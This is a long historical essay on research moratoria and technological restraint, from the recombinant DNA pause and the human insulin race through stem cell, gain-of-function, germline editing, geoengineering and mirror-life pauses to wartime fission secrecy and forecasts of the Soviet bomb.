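The rules became a much greater obstacle when researchers moved from rat genes to human genes. Gilbert's group had succeeded with rat insulin in 1978 and wanted to repeat the method with the human gene, for which the rules required a P4 laboratory. Biogen, a new company that Gilbert advised, arranged a month at Porton Down, a military research centre in England. The researchers had accidentally contaminated their material while preparing for the trip and discovered this only after doing much of the work. The month ended before they could start again.

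Lilly, which had begun to fund the UCSF group, sent Ullrich to its laboratory in France, where the containment rules were slightly less strict. He failed too, partly because his materials became contaminated on the way.

Genentech avoided natural human DNA. Scientists already knew the order of the amino acids in insulin, so a chemist could work out a DNA sequence that encodes them and build it from simple ingredients. At City of Hope, a medical centre near Los Angeles, Keiichi Itakura had improved Khorana's method so much that building a gene took weeks instead of years. Genentech contracted with Itakura and his colleague Arthur Riggs in early 1977.

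The team first made the gene for somatostatin, a much smaller human hormone with little commercial value. By August 1977 bacteria were producing it, the first time anyone had made a human protein this way. Insulin was harder because it consists of two chains. The team built a gene for each chain and put the genes into separate bacteria. Each chain came attached to a large bacterial protein, so Riggs designed a link that the researchers could break chemically to release it. They purified the two chains and joined them, obtaining human insulin on August 24, 1978. Lilly signed an agreement with Genentech and first sold the insulin in 1983.

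According to Stern, the NIH guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic genes. The NIH worried mainly that DNA taken from an animal might carry an unknown virus or harmful gene, but a gene assembled from chemicals contained only what the chemist had put there. Genentech could therefore work in a rented warehouse in South San Francisco with minimal precautions, while its competitors travelled to military and industrial laboratories in Europe.

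### What bound a company without NIH money

The guidelines were conditions for receiving NIH funds, so no federal law required a privately funded company to follow them. Critics pointed out this gap at a public hearing in 1976. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA research from 1977 on, but none became law. Cambridge's rules applied to everyone in the city, but most cities had no such rules.

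Cook-Deegan nevertheless found that companies generally complied voluntarily. They had practical reasons to, since they depended on university scientists whose NIH grants were at risk, and a scandal could have led Congress to pass a stricter law. In 1980 Genentech and Lilly voluntarily sent the NIH committee their proposals for large-scale production. Lilly also needed FDA approval for its insulin, so it had good reason to avoid antagonizing regulators.

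Cohen suggested that Stanford's patent could fill the gap, because the university intended to require companies to follow the guidelines as a condition of their licences. But Stanford did not receive its first patent on the technique until December 1980, so the patent could not have restrained anyone during the insulin race.

The guidelines had force because universities depended on NIH money. Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist, openly called the dangers of recombinant DNA imaginary. In late 1977 an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, and his funding for recombinant DNA work stopped for five months. Investigators then concluded that he had followed the safety rules and that the problem was bureaucratic.

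### Did regulation decide the race?

Yi thinks the race for human insulin might have ended differently without Asilomar. Boyer had seen regulatory trouble disrupt other projects and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. Riggs later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". The rules also affected Genentech's competitors directly. Gilbert's group had only a month at Porton Down, whereas at home it could have replaced its contaminated material and tried again.

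Stern gives more weight to each team's goals. The university groups were studying how genes work, and they could learn more from cDNA than from a gene they had designed themselves. They also had students to train. Rutter recalled an intense race with Gilbert for the rat gene but said there was no race for the commercial product. The university teams began serious work on human insulin only in the summer of 1978, when Genentech had nearly finished.

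Genentech had worked towards a product from the start. It would probably have gone bankrupt without one, and it hired specialists wherever it could find them. By the summer of 1978 it had a way to harvest the insulin, while Gilbert's group at Harvard did not. Stern concludes that even if the Harvard group had succeeded at Porton Down, it would have been much further than Genentech from a commercial product.

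Stern's explanation fits the evidence on the commercial race better. If Gilbert had been free to work at Harvard, he might have produced human insulin at about the same time as Genentech, but he would still have needed to purify it and increase the yield. Genentech also had its own reasons for choosing a synthetic gene. Boyer had already worked with Riggs and Itakura on a small piece of synthetic DNA, and their method was quick.

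The rules may have had more effect on who got the scientific credit for being first. They also influenced which techniques received funding. Gene synthesis had seemed a minor branch of chemistry, but it suddenly became valuable because a company needed a way to avoid P4 containment. This evidence comes from only one race among three main teams, however, and accidental contamination ruined two of the decisive experiments.

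### Did the moratorium work?

Cook-Deegan concludes that scientists observed the moratorium. He knows of no violations during the voluntary phase from 1974 to 1975, and of only two after the NIH guidelines took effect. One was the UCSF experiment, which began as a mistake. The other was deliberate. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without permission. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department.

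Cook-Deegan argues that scientists complied at first because they took the danger seriously, and later because a breach could have damaged public trust and brought stricter laws. He doubts they would have been as patient with heavier or less flexible rules. As the danger came to seem more speculative and the rewards grew, researchers had more reason to break the rules.

The absence of known violations is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, because nobody inspected laboratories during the voluntary phase. The breach at UCSF stayed out of the public record for about seven months, even though several people in the laboratory knew about it and the NIH's deputy director for science had heard of it informally. A forbidden experiment in 1974 could have stayed secret too. But scientists gain credit by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed the violation. Few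 laboratories could do the work, which also made it harder to hide.

Most researchers gave up little under the moratorium, because it was short, covered a small part of the field, and left anyone affected free to work on something else. Scientists could also expect the Asilomar meeting to settle what came next. Cook-Deegan's evidence therefore provides stronger support for short, narrow pauses among people who know one another than for long ones.

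### Two views of Asilomar

Walters considers Asilomar a model of responsible science. In 1974 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the risks, and laboratory workers were known to have caught fatal diseases from ordinary microbes. He thinks that caution was reasonable even though recombinant DNA turned out to pose no unique danger, and that scientists gained public confidence by raising the alarm before anybody was hurt.

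Some scientists had thought from the beginning that caution would do too much harm. At an earlier Asilomar meeting, in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety measures would slow cancer research. Even if five or ten people died, he said, that might be a small number compared with the lives the research would save. Delaying insulin probably did less harm, because most diabetics could already use animal insulin.

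Other critics object that the organisers kept some questions off the agenda. David Baltimore, who opened the 1975 conference, excluded the genetic engineering of people and the military uses of gene splicing from the discussion. He thought these questions could obscure the technical problem of laboratory safety. Only one session dealt with legal and social issues. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control of the research, but did not. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

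The participants had their own interests at stake even in the technical questions. Stanley Falkow, who worked on plasmids, complained that virologists had too much influence and that the strictest prohibitions fell on researchers who worked with bacteria. Berg was one of the few people at the meeting who knew that Stanford had applied for a patent three months earlier, and he feared that publicity about it would derail the safety talks. When Robert Helling, who had worked with Cohen and Boyer on their first experiment, asked Cohen about the application, Cohen refused to discuss it.

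The narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree in less than four days. They might have agreed on nothing if they had also had to settle eugenics, biological weapons and the ownership of genes. But the people who had been left out later appeared at the Cambridge council, in Congress, and at a 1977 forum of the National Academy of Sciences, where protesters sang "We shall not be cloned". Fredrickson, the NIH director, estimated that the controversy took up at least half of his time from 1976 to 1978.

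The Cambridge review board was a small test of what wider participation might have changed. The residents on the board had no stake in the research, yet they reached nearly the same conclusion about safety as the scientists. This suggests that the Asilomar organisers had less to fear from outsiders than they thought, at least on safety. The board did not try to settle the larger questions that Signer had wanted to raise.

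### Did clear rules bring biotechnology to Cambridge?

Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology, and supporters of regulation sometimes credit its 1977 ordinance. They argue that companies prefer a city that has already debated and written its rules, because a city without rules may impose a ban after they have built a laboratory. The sequence of events gives this argument some support. In 1981 Cambridge extended its ordinance to cover commercial work, and Biogen opened a laboratory there the next year. Genetics Institute, another early company, dropped plans to settle in neighbouring Somerville after residents objected. It began in Boston and later moved to Cambridge.

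But both companies had other reasons to be in Cambridge. Biogen's founders included Gilbert, who worked at Harvard, and Phillip Sharp, who worked at MIT. Two Harvard biologists founded Genetics Institute. The city also had empty industrial land next to MIT, and much of its growth in biotechnology came in the 1990s and later, long after most of the controversy had ended.

Genentech grew up in South San Francisco without a similar local battle, and an equally important group of companies formed around it. A biotechnology industry could therefore form without clear rules, but both places did have leading research universities and investors willing to fund their scientists.

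The earlier ban also drove away at least one important researcher. Tom Maniatis, a Harvard biologist who needed to clone mammalian genes, took his work to Cold Spring Harbor and then moved to the California Institute of Technology. He returned to Harvard in 1981 and was one of the two founders of Genetics Institute. The ordinance may have reassured companies that already wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, but there is little evidence that it attracted companies that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

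## Did other research pauses hold, and what did they cost those who paused?

The leading researchers in the field asked for the recombinant DNA moratorium, which lasted seven months. Later pauses have lasted years, often against the wishes of the people who had to stop. The best-measured case is American research on human embryonic stem cells, which the federal government restricted in 2001 by limiting what its grants could pay for.

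### Embryonic stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin became the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. Researchers had to destroy embryos to obtain them, so many Americans objected to paying for the work. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines, which are stocks of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory. State governments, companies and charities could still pay for research on new lines, but scientists who also had federal grants had to do this work in a separate laboratory. The approved lines had little medical value because mouse cells had contaminated most of them.

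Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting later papers that cited 16 important early articles on these cells. A fall in the American share of these papers would have proved little by itself, since other countries were catching up in many sciences. They therefore made the same count for RNA interference, a method of switching genes off that was also new and fashionable in 1998 but that the funding policy did not affect. They used the American share of that field to estimate how stem cell research would have developed without the restriction.

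By this measure, American output was about 51 percent below the expected level in 2001 and about 59 percent below it in 2002 and 2003. The shortfall was largest in 2003, at 60 percent. It averaged 29 percent from 2004 to 2007 and was no longer statistically significant by 2007.

The August announcement cannot explain most of the fall in 2001, because papers published that year usually reported work begun earlier. Furman and colleagues attribute the fall to uncertainty about what the winner of the 2000 presidential election would do. The new administration had also frozen stem cell proposals while it reviewed the policy. The threat of a restriction may therefore have deterred researchers before the announcement.

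The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other institutions did not. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. American scientists also worked with colleagues in countries with looser rules, and the number of papers with both American and foreign authors fell only in 2001. State funding came too late to start the recovery, because no state awarded research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005.

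Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant effect on total American output. They counted 1,847 papers from 1999 to 2010, and the United States had 34 percent of them, the same as its share of papers on RNA interference. This result is compatible with an early shortfall, because the field published only 42 papers in the five years after Thomson's discovery, so even a severe shortfall then would barely change the total for the whole period.

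Their figures also show which countries gained.

| Country or group | Share of embryonic stem cell papers | Share of RNA interference papers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 34% |
| 34 countries with permissive rules | 54% | 37% |
| of which South Korea, Israel and Singapore | 13% | 4% |
| of which China | 6% | 13% |
| 10 countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 25% |

The permissive countries' gains seem to have come mainly from Germany, Japan and others that restricted the research itself, not from the United States. But permissive rules alone were not enough, since China, which had them, did worse in this field than in RNA interference.

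It was also hard to judge how far ahead the rivals were. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk claimed to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos, which seemed to put his country far in front, but investigators found he had fabricated the results. The most important advance of the period came from Japan, despite its restrictive rules. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells. A year later his laboratory and Thomson's both did this with human cells, so researchers could do much of the work without embryos.

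President Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009, after seven and a half years. It had shifted American research towards rich universities and a few states, with California producing 30 percent of the country's papers. But papers are an incomplete measure of a lead, and neither study shows whether the United States lost patents or treatments because of the delay.

### Making pathogens more dangerous

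Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial kind makes a virus or bacterium more harmful or more contagious, usually to learn how it might evolve. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments of this kind. They extended it until January 2013 to give governments time to write rules. When they ended it, they said that laboratories with American funding or in countries without rules should keep waiting. No laboratory is known to have violated the pause. The two leaders lost little by pausing, because they had already finished their main experiments and both published them during the pause.

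The next pause began in October 2014, when the Obama administration responded to several accidents at federal laboratories by stopping new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It also asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The NIH halted 21 projects, then exempted ten of them. Some scientists, for example, needed a modified MERS virus that could infect mice so that they could test treatments. The pause ended in December 2017, when the NIH could again fund such work after a special review.

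Which projects the pause covered depended on how officials defined the research. In 2016 the NIH decided that a project on bat coronaviruses, partly carried out at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, fell outside the pause, but told the researchers to stop if their modified viruses grew more than ten times as well as the originals. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, this decision became part of a bitter dispute about whether the United States had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan.

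President Trump ordered a broader stop on May 5, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, a new oversight policy from the previous administration was due to take effect the next day. Trump's order told officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) describes the order as a pause until the government had a safer and more enforceable policy. Reason (2025) reported that the White House missed its September deadline. The White House published the replacement in July 2026, almost 15 months after the order.

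The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The ban covers work that risks any of seven listed outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible or resistant to treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. An independent board must review projects that might fall under the ban. It can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declare that their work does not qualify, a check that the voluntary pauses lacked. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

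The 2025 suspension of borderline projects was still in force in early October 2026, 17 months after it began. It will continue until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the review system. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the planned implementation date, and institutions have until January 2027 to set up their own review panels.

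The policy does not prohibit privately funded research, but institutions with federal life sciences grants must report such work every year. It also cannot stop foreign governments from funding the experiments, though it encourages them to stop. Unless Congress passes a law, companies that take no federal money are therefore about as free as Genentech was in 1977.

Scientists disagree about whether the policy will make people safer. The American Society for Microbiology warned, in a statement quoted by CIDRAP, that shutting down the policy's broadly defined categories of research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation think the wording is too vague. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes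 the policy and says it bars experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He also thinks no list could cover every dangerous experiment, which is a good reason to use judgement. But researchers who cannot tell what the rules allow may abandon useful work too, as American stem cell researchers seem to have done in 2001.

### The American supersonic airliner

In the 1960s the American government paid most of the cost of developing Boeing's supersonic airliner. Britain and France were building Concorde, the Soviet Union was building the Tupolev Tu-144, and supporters of the American aircraft warned that the country would lose its lead in aviation. Critics objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the ozone layer. Congress stopped the funding in March 1971, when both rival aircraft had flown but Boeing had not finished a prototype.

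The rivals gained little. Concorde burned a lot of fuel to carry about 100 passengers, and many countries did not allow it to fly at supersonic speed over land. Only British Airways and Air France bought it, and they retired it in 2003. The Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Meanwhile, Boeing sold more than 1,500 of its 747, a slower aircraft that could carry several times as many people as Concorde.

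The cancellation eliminated thousands of jobs at Boeing. Europeans also learned from Concorde how to control an aircraft electronically and how to build one across several countries, which may have helped Airbus become Boeing's main competitor. But losing the supersonic race did the United States almost no harm, because there was so little demand for supersonic airliners. When the American company Boom flew a supersonic test aircraft in January 2025, no other country had a supersonic airliner in service.

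Congress had good reasons to doubt that the aircraft would be profitable, but it could not be sure. The case shows that a country can safely let rivals go ahead with a bad investment, but it is much weaker evidence about stopping work on a technology that everyone expects to be profitable.

### Editing human embryos

Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so that any resulting child can pass the change on. In 2015 an international summit of scientists issued a non-binding statement that it would be irresponsible to use the technique in a pregnancy until it was safe and society broadly agreed to its use. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born the following year.

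He Jiankui probably expected fame for creating gene-edited babies, but other scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made it a specific crime to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called for a temporary worldwide moratorium on making genetically edited children. They included Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 call to defer recombinant DNA experiments.

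The breach did not set off a race. Many countries already prohibited the practice, and since 2015 Congress has prevented the FDA from considering applications for trials. Companies also had a better use for gene editing in treating people who were already ill, without affecting their descendants. Regulators approved the first such treatment, for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder, in late 2023. The leaders in gene editing could therefore keep working in the field without editing embryos.

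Investors have since become interested in embryo editing. In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to study it as a way to prevent inherited disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million. Both said they would begin with laboratory research. That May, three professional and industry groups called for a ten-year moratorium on using embryo editing to create children. No birth of a gene-edited child has been confirmed since the three in He's experiment, so the restraint on pregnancies still seems to hold in late 2026, but companies are now preparing for its end.

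### Cooling the planet

The best-known form of solar geoengineering would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that it could provide benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. These figures are speculative, since nobody knows how much harm the particles might do, for example by changing rainfall. Even so, a technology that looks this cheap should tempt governments, but none has deployed it.

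Climate scientists mostly avoided the subject of solar geoengineering until 2006, when the Nobel prizewinner Paul Crutzen published an essay on it in a leading journal. The number of papers then rose more than twentyfold in two years, but field experiments remained rare. In 2021 a Harvard team called off a balloon flight in Sweden after objections from environmental groups and representatives of the indigenous Saami people, although the flight would not have released any particles. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

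This restraint has weakened. In 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million in funding for research that included small outdoor experiments, and Stardust, an Israeli-American company developing reflective particles, raised $60 million. Some American states, however, have banned geoengineering. As of late 2026, the restraint on outdoor research no longer holds, but the restraint on deployment does, since nobody is known to have tried to cool the whole planet.

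### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, but living things use only one. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the reversed forms. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that attack bacteria all depend on the shapes of molecules, so they might not work against it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium could spread unchecked, and called on researchers not to create one. A lawyer's opinion piece in Mint notes that Kate Adamala, the lead author, had shared a major American grant for research towards mirror cells. The piece describes the result as a moratorium that has held so far, and there has been no public sign since then that anyone has resumed the work. The American policy of July 2026 gave the moratorium some official backing by prohibiting federal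 funding for creating mirror organisms.

The halt has not yet faced a serious test. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody had to give up a result that was within reach. They also wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these could be used to make longer-lasting drugs. Some of that work would also make a mirror cell easier to build, and researchers have not agreed on where it should stop.

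### What makes restraint last?

The opinion piece in Mint proposes that five conditions made the mirror life halt possible. The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, and the research community was small. No state had tied its competitive position to developing the capability first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. According to the piece, the halt might have failed if any one of these conditions had been missing.

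The table applies these conditions to the other cases too. The scores are rough judgements, and "partly" means that the evidence is mixed or that the condition has changed.

| Case | Harm seen as uncontainable | No commercial money | Small community | No state rivalry | Pioneers willing to stop | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell funding limit, 2001–2009 | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes for federal money, but research continued |
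| Bird flu pause, 2012–2013 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a year |
| American limits on pathogen research, 2014–2017 and since 2025 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, with exemptions, for federal money |
| American supersonic airliner, from 1971 | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, for about 50 years |
| Germline editing | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Mostly, with one known breach |
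| Geoengineering | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes for deployment, no longer for outdoor research |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for almost two years |

The five conditions fit the voluntary pauses fairly well. Flu researchers met most of them and kept their promise, while germline editing had spread to so many laboratories that one determined scientist could ignore the consensus. Restraint in germline editing and geoengineering also weakened around the time investors arrived. However, the longest-lasting case in the table, the supersonic airliner, met only one of the conditions. Congress could end the project without persuading Boeing because the company needed public money to build the plane.

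*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, explains that case better. Maas finds that restraint by one actor is more likely when a technology takes a long time to develop, has an uncertain payoff and has no profitable uses along the way. Restraint is also more likely if a single institution controls the work or the public dislikes the technology. The supersonic airliner had most of these features, and mirror life has several. Embryonic stem cells lacked the most important one, because the research was useful long before anyone had a treatment to sell, and donors and state governments would pay for it.

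AI Impacts puts more weight on social norms, especially when regulators enforce them. Its examples include nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but a company that ran them against the rules would have lost its standing in medicine. The ethics boards that approve trials also have reason to be cautious, because people will blame them for a death in a trial but not for the deaths a faster vaccine would have prevented.

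A restriction that begins as a pause may also last because it keeps the technology from becoming good enough to attract defenders. In the United States, safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build, according to AI Impacts, so companies built fewer and had less chance to learn how to build them cheaply. Opponents of geoengineering say nobody has shown it to be safe, but they also oppose the experiments that could provide evidence.

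AI Impacts acknowledges that its cases have an important weakness, because it is unclear who could have captured the benefits. A faster vaccine would have saved many lives, but its maker might not have earned much more. The incentive that people resisted could therefore have been either closer to $10 billion or closer to $1 trillion.

### Forgotten technologies and worthless ones

People may underestimate how often restraint works, because they remember the weapons that countries built and forget the ones they abandoned. Maas lists many abandoned projects, including nuclear-powered aircraft, weather control for military use and an early Soviet computer network. Most of the 30 or more states that considered or began nuclear weapons programmes gave them up. English investors also neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries, partly because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

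Once a project has ended, people also tend to assume that it could never have worked. Maas argues that this assumption hides cases where governments gave up something useful because of its risks, a treaty or public pressure.

Many abandoned technologies were poor investments, so dropping them does not show that a government would give up something it badly wanted. Counting them makes restraint look easier than it is. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and expensive, and long-range missiles left them with little purpose. In the 1960s the United States put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, then lost interest as communications satellites improved.

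AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* tries to avoid this problem by looking only for cases in which somebody had a strong incentive to continue. It has investigated three (geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials) and lists others that might qualify, such as the genetic engineering of humans. Restraint occurred in all three, at least in some countries, because the researchers chose cases where it had. Calculating a success rate would also require a list of technologies that people tried and failed to stop, which neither AI Impacts nor Maas provides.

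### Do technologies jump ahead after a pause?

A pause could also fail by creating an overhang, which happens when an important input, such as engines for cars or chips for AI, keeps improving while work on the technology itself has stopped. When the pause ends, developers can use the better input immediately, and the technology may quickly return to its old trend.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where steady growth paused because of an outside cause and then rapidly returned to its earlier trend, and found no good examples. Some graphs had the right shape, but the pause had no outside cause. Nobody had stopped work on optical cables, for instance, but progress stalled and then jumped because the next design needed three improvements at once.

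The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted attempts on it in 1939, and apart from one new record in 1947 there was little progress until 1963. By then private buyers could get jet engines developed for military aircraft. Jet-powered cars raised the record very quickly for two years, though not quite to the level expected from the earlier trend, and then progress stopped again. A contributor to the online discussion *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* thought the American navy between the world wars might be a partial example, but found no similar pattern in the navies of other great powers.

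Heninger suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely and often replace it with permanent rules. Investors and skilled people may leave the field and be slow to return. The input may also improve more slowly once one of its main customers stops buying.

American pathogen research fits the first reason, because each pause since 2014 has led to further regulation. Stem cell research fits it less well, because the government lifted its restriction, but there was no leap there either. American output had returned to about the expected level by 2007 without exceeding it. This is only weak evidence against overhang, because private and foreign money kept the research going throughout.

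Heninger's search may also have missed short or partial cases. Recombinant DNA research moved very fast after 1976, helped by sequencing and gene synthesis methods that had improved during the restrictions. The review mentions the Asilomar conference only as an example of a ban that led to lasting rules, and it wrongly describes the 1974 moratorium as covering all recombinant DNA experiments. It also does not report how many of the graphs included a pause with an outside cause, so it is hard to know how many real tests of the idea they contain.

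In both the land speed and recombinant DNA cases, the inputs kept improving because people wanted them for other purposes. Racing drivers were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so the engines developed just as quickly without them. A reader commenting on the review at AI Impacts argued that the same might happen with AI, because computing power would keep getting cheaper whether or not developers paused. Heninger expects the effect to be smaller for AI, because AI developers are among the largest buyers of their chips, and chipmakers would have less reason to improve them if those customers stopped training larger models.

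## What happens when the rivals are states that cannot inspect each other?

Most of the researchers in the earlier cases published their work and depended on funders who could punish them. Rival governments can hide their laboratories, and no court or funding agency has authority over them. Scientists and governments have nevertheless tried several times to hold back nuclear and biological weapons.

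### Physicists try to keep fission secret

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms by hitting them with neutrons, a reaction called fission. If each split released more neutrons, these could split more atoms in a chain reaction and release enormous energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In New York in early 1939, he urged other physicists to stop publishing on chain reactions so that Germany would not learn whether they were possible.

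Szilard's plan would have held followers back while the leaders went on working. He did not ask anyone to stop the research, so his plan was more like a trade secret than like the Berg letter of 1974.

Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, shows how close the plan came to succeeding. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first replied "Nuts!" In March, just after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, and he asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. Their friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris, where Frédéric Joliot's group was doing similar experiments. Weisskopf proposed that physicists still submit papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts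 privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support.

Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science, and his group had already published the discovery that fission releases neutrons. He also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, his group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. On April 22 *Nature* published the group's estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and both countries began official research. Szilard's plan failed because it required every leading group to agree.

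Secrecy worked better in 1940, when war had changed people's minds. Szilard persuaded several physicists to withhold papers, including one that outlined how a reactor could make the element later called plutonium. Fermi lost his temper but withheld a measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs. But that June the *Physical Review* printed a letter describing the first step towards plutonium, and scientists, including some in Britain, protested its publication.

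Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then arranged for journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. He told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, which partly eased Joliot's worry about losing credit. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, calls the arrangement purely voluntary and very successful.

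### Did the silence slow Germany and alert the Soviet Union?

Weart thinks publishing the carbon measurement might have changed the course of the war. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical choices were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded from an experiment that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. Germany then depended on heavy water from Norway, and *Piles of piles* (2020) describes how Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly disrupted the supply. Fermi's figure might have shown the Germans that pure graphite would work.

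*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives reasons to doubt this. Bothe's graphite was less pure than any that Fermi considered. It contained about seven parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, pointed out the boron within months. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the boron but thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make.

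The Americans succeeded largely because they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania for making graphite. Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was also short of coke. Park and colleagues do not discuss the secrecy of Fermi's figure, but their evidence suggests that the lack of material held Germany back more than the lack of information. Publishing the figure might have led the Germans to look for purer graphite a year earlier, although they might not have found any.

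Secrecy could also alert a rival. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from foreign journals. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts how he concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend a Soviet one.

A year before Flerov raised the alarm, another physicist had urged a military nuclear programme in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941). In September 1941 a Soviet spy in London reported that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that such intelligence reports drew the Kremlin's interest.

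Secrecy probably did less to slow Germany and alert the Soviet Union than people often conclude from this history, because German physicists learned of the boron by themselves and Soviet spies learned far more than anyone could infer from the journals' silence.

### How long did the American monopoly last?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on July 16, 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own on August 29, 1949, 49 months later. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* compares this gap with what well-informed Americans had expected.

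| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if it worked in complete secrecy |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | About the end of 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
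| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

People with more access to secrets tended to make worse forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Groves knew that his organisation controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, but uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful. He also judged the Soviet economy by peacetime standards, whereas Stalin could ignore civilian needs and seize factories in occupied countries. Many forecasters never specified whether they meant a first test or a usable stockpile, and "five years" remained a common estimate even as time passed.

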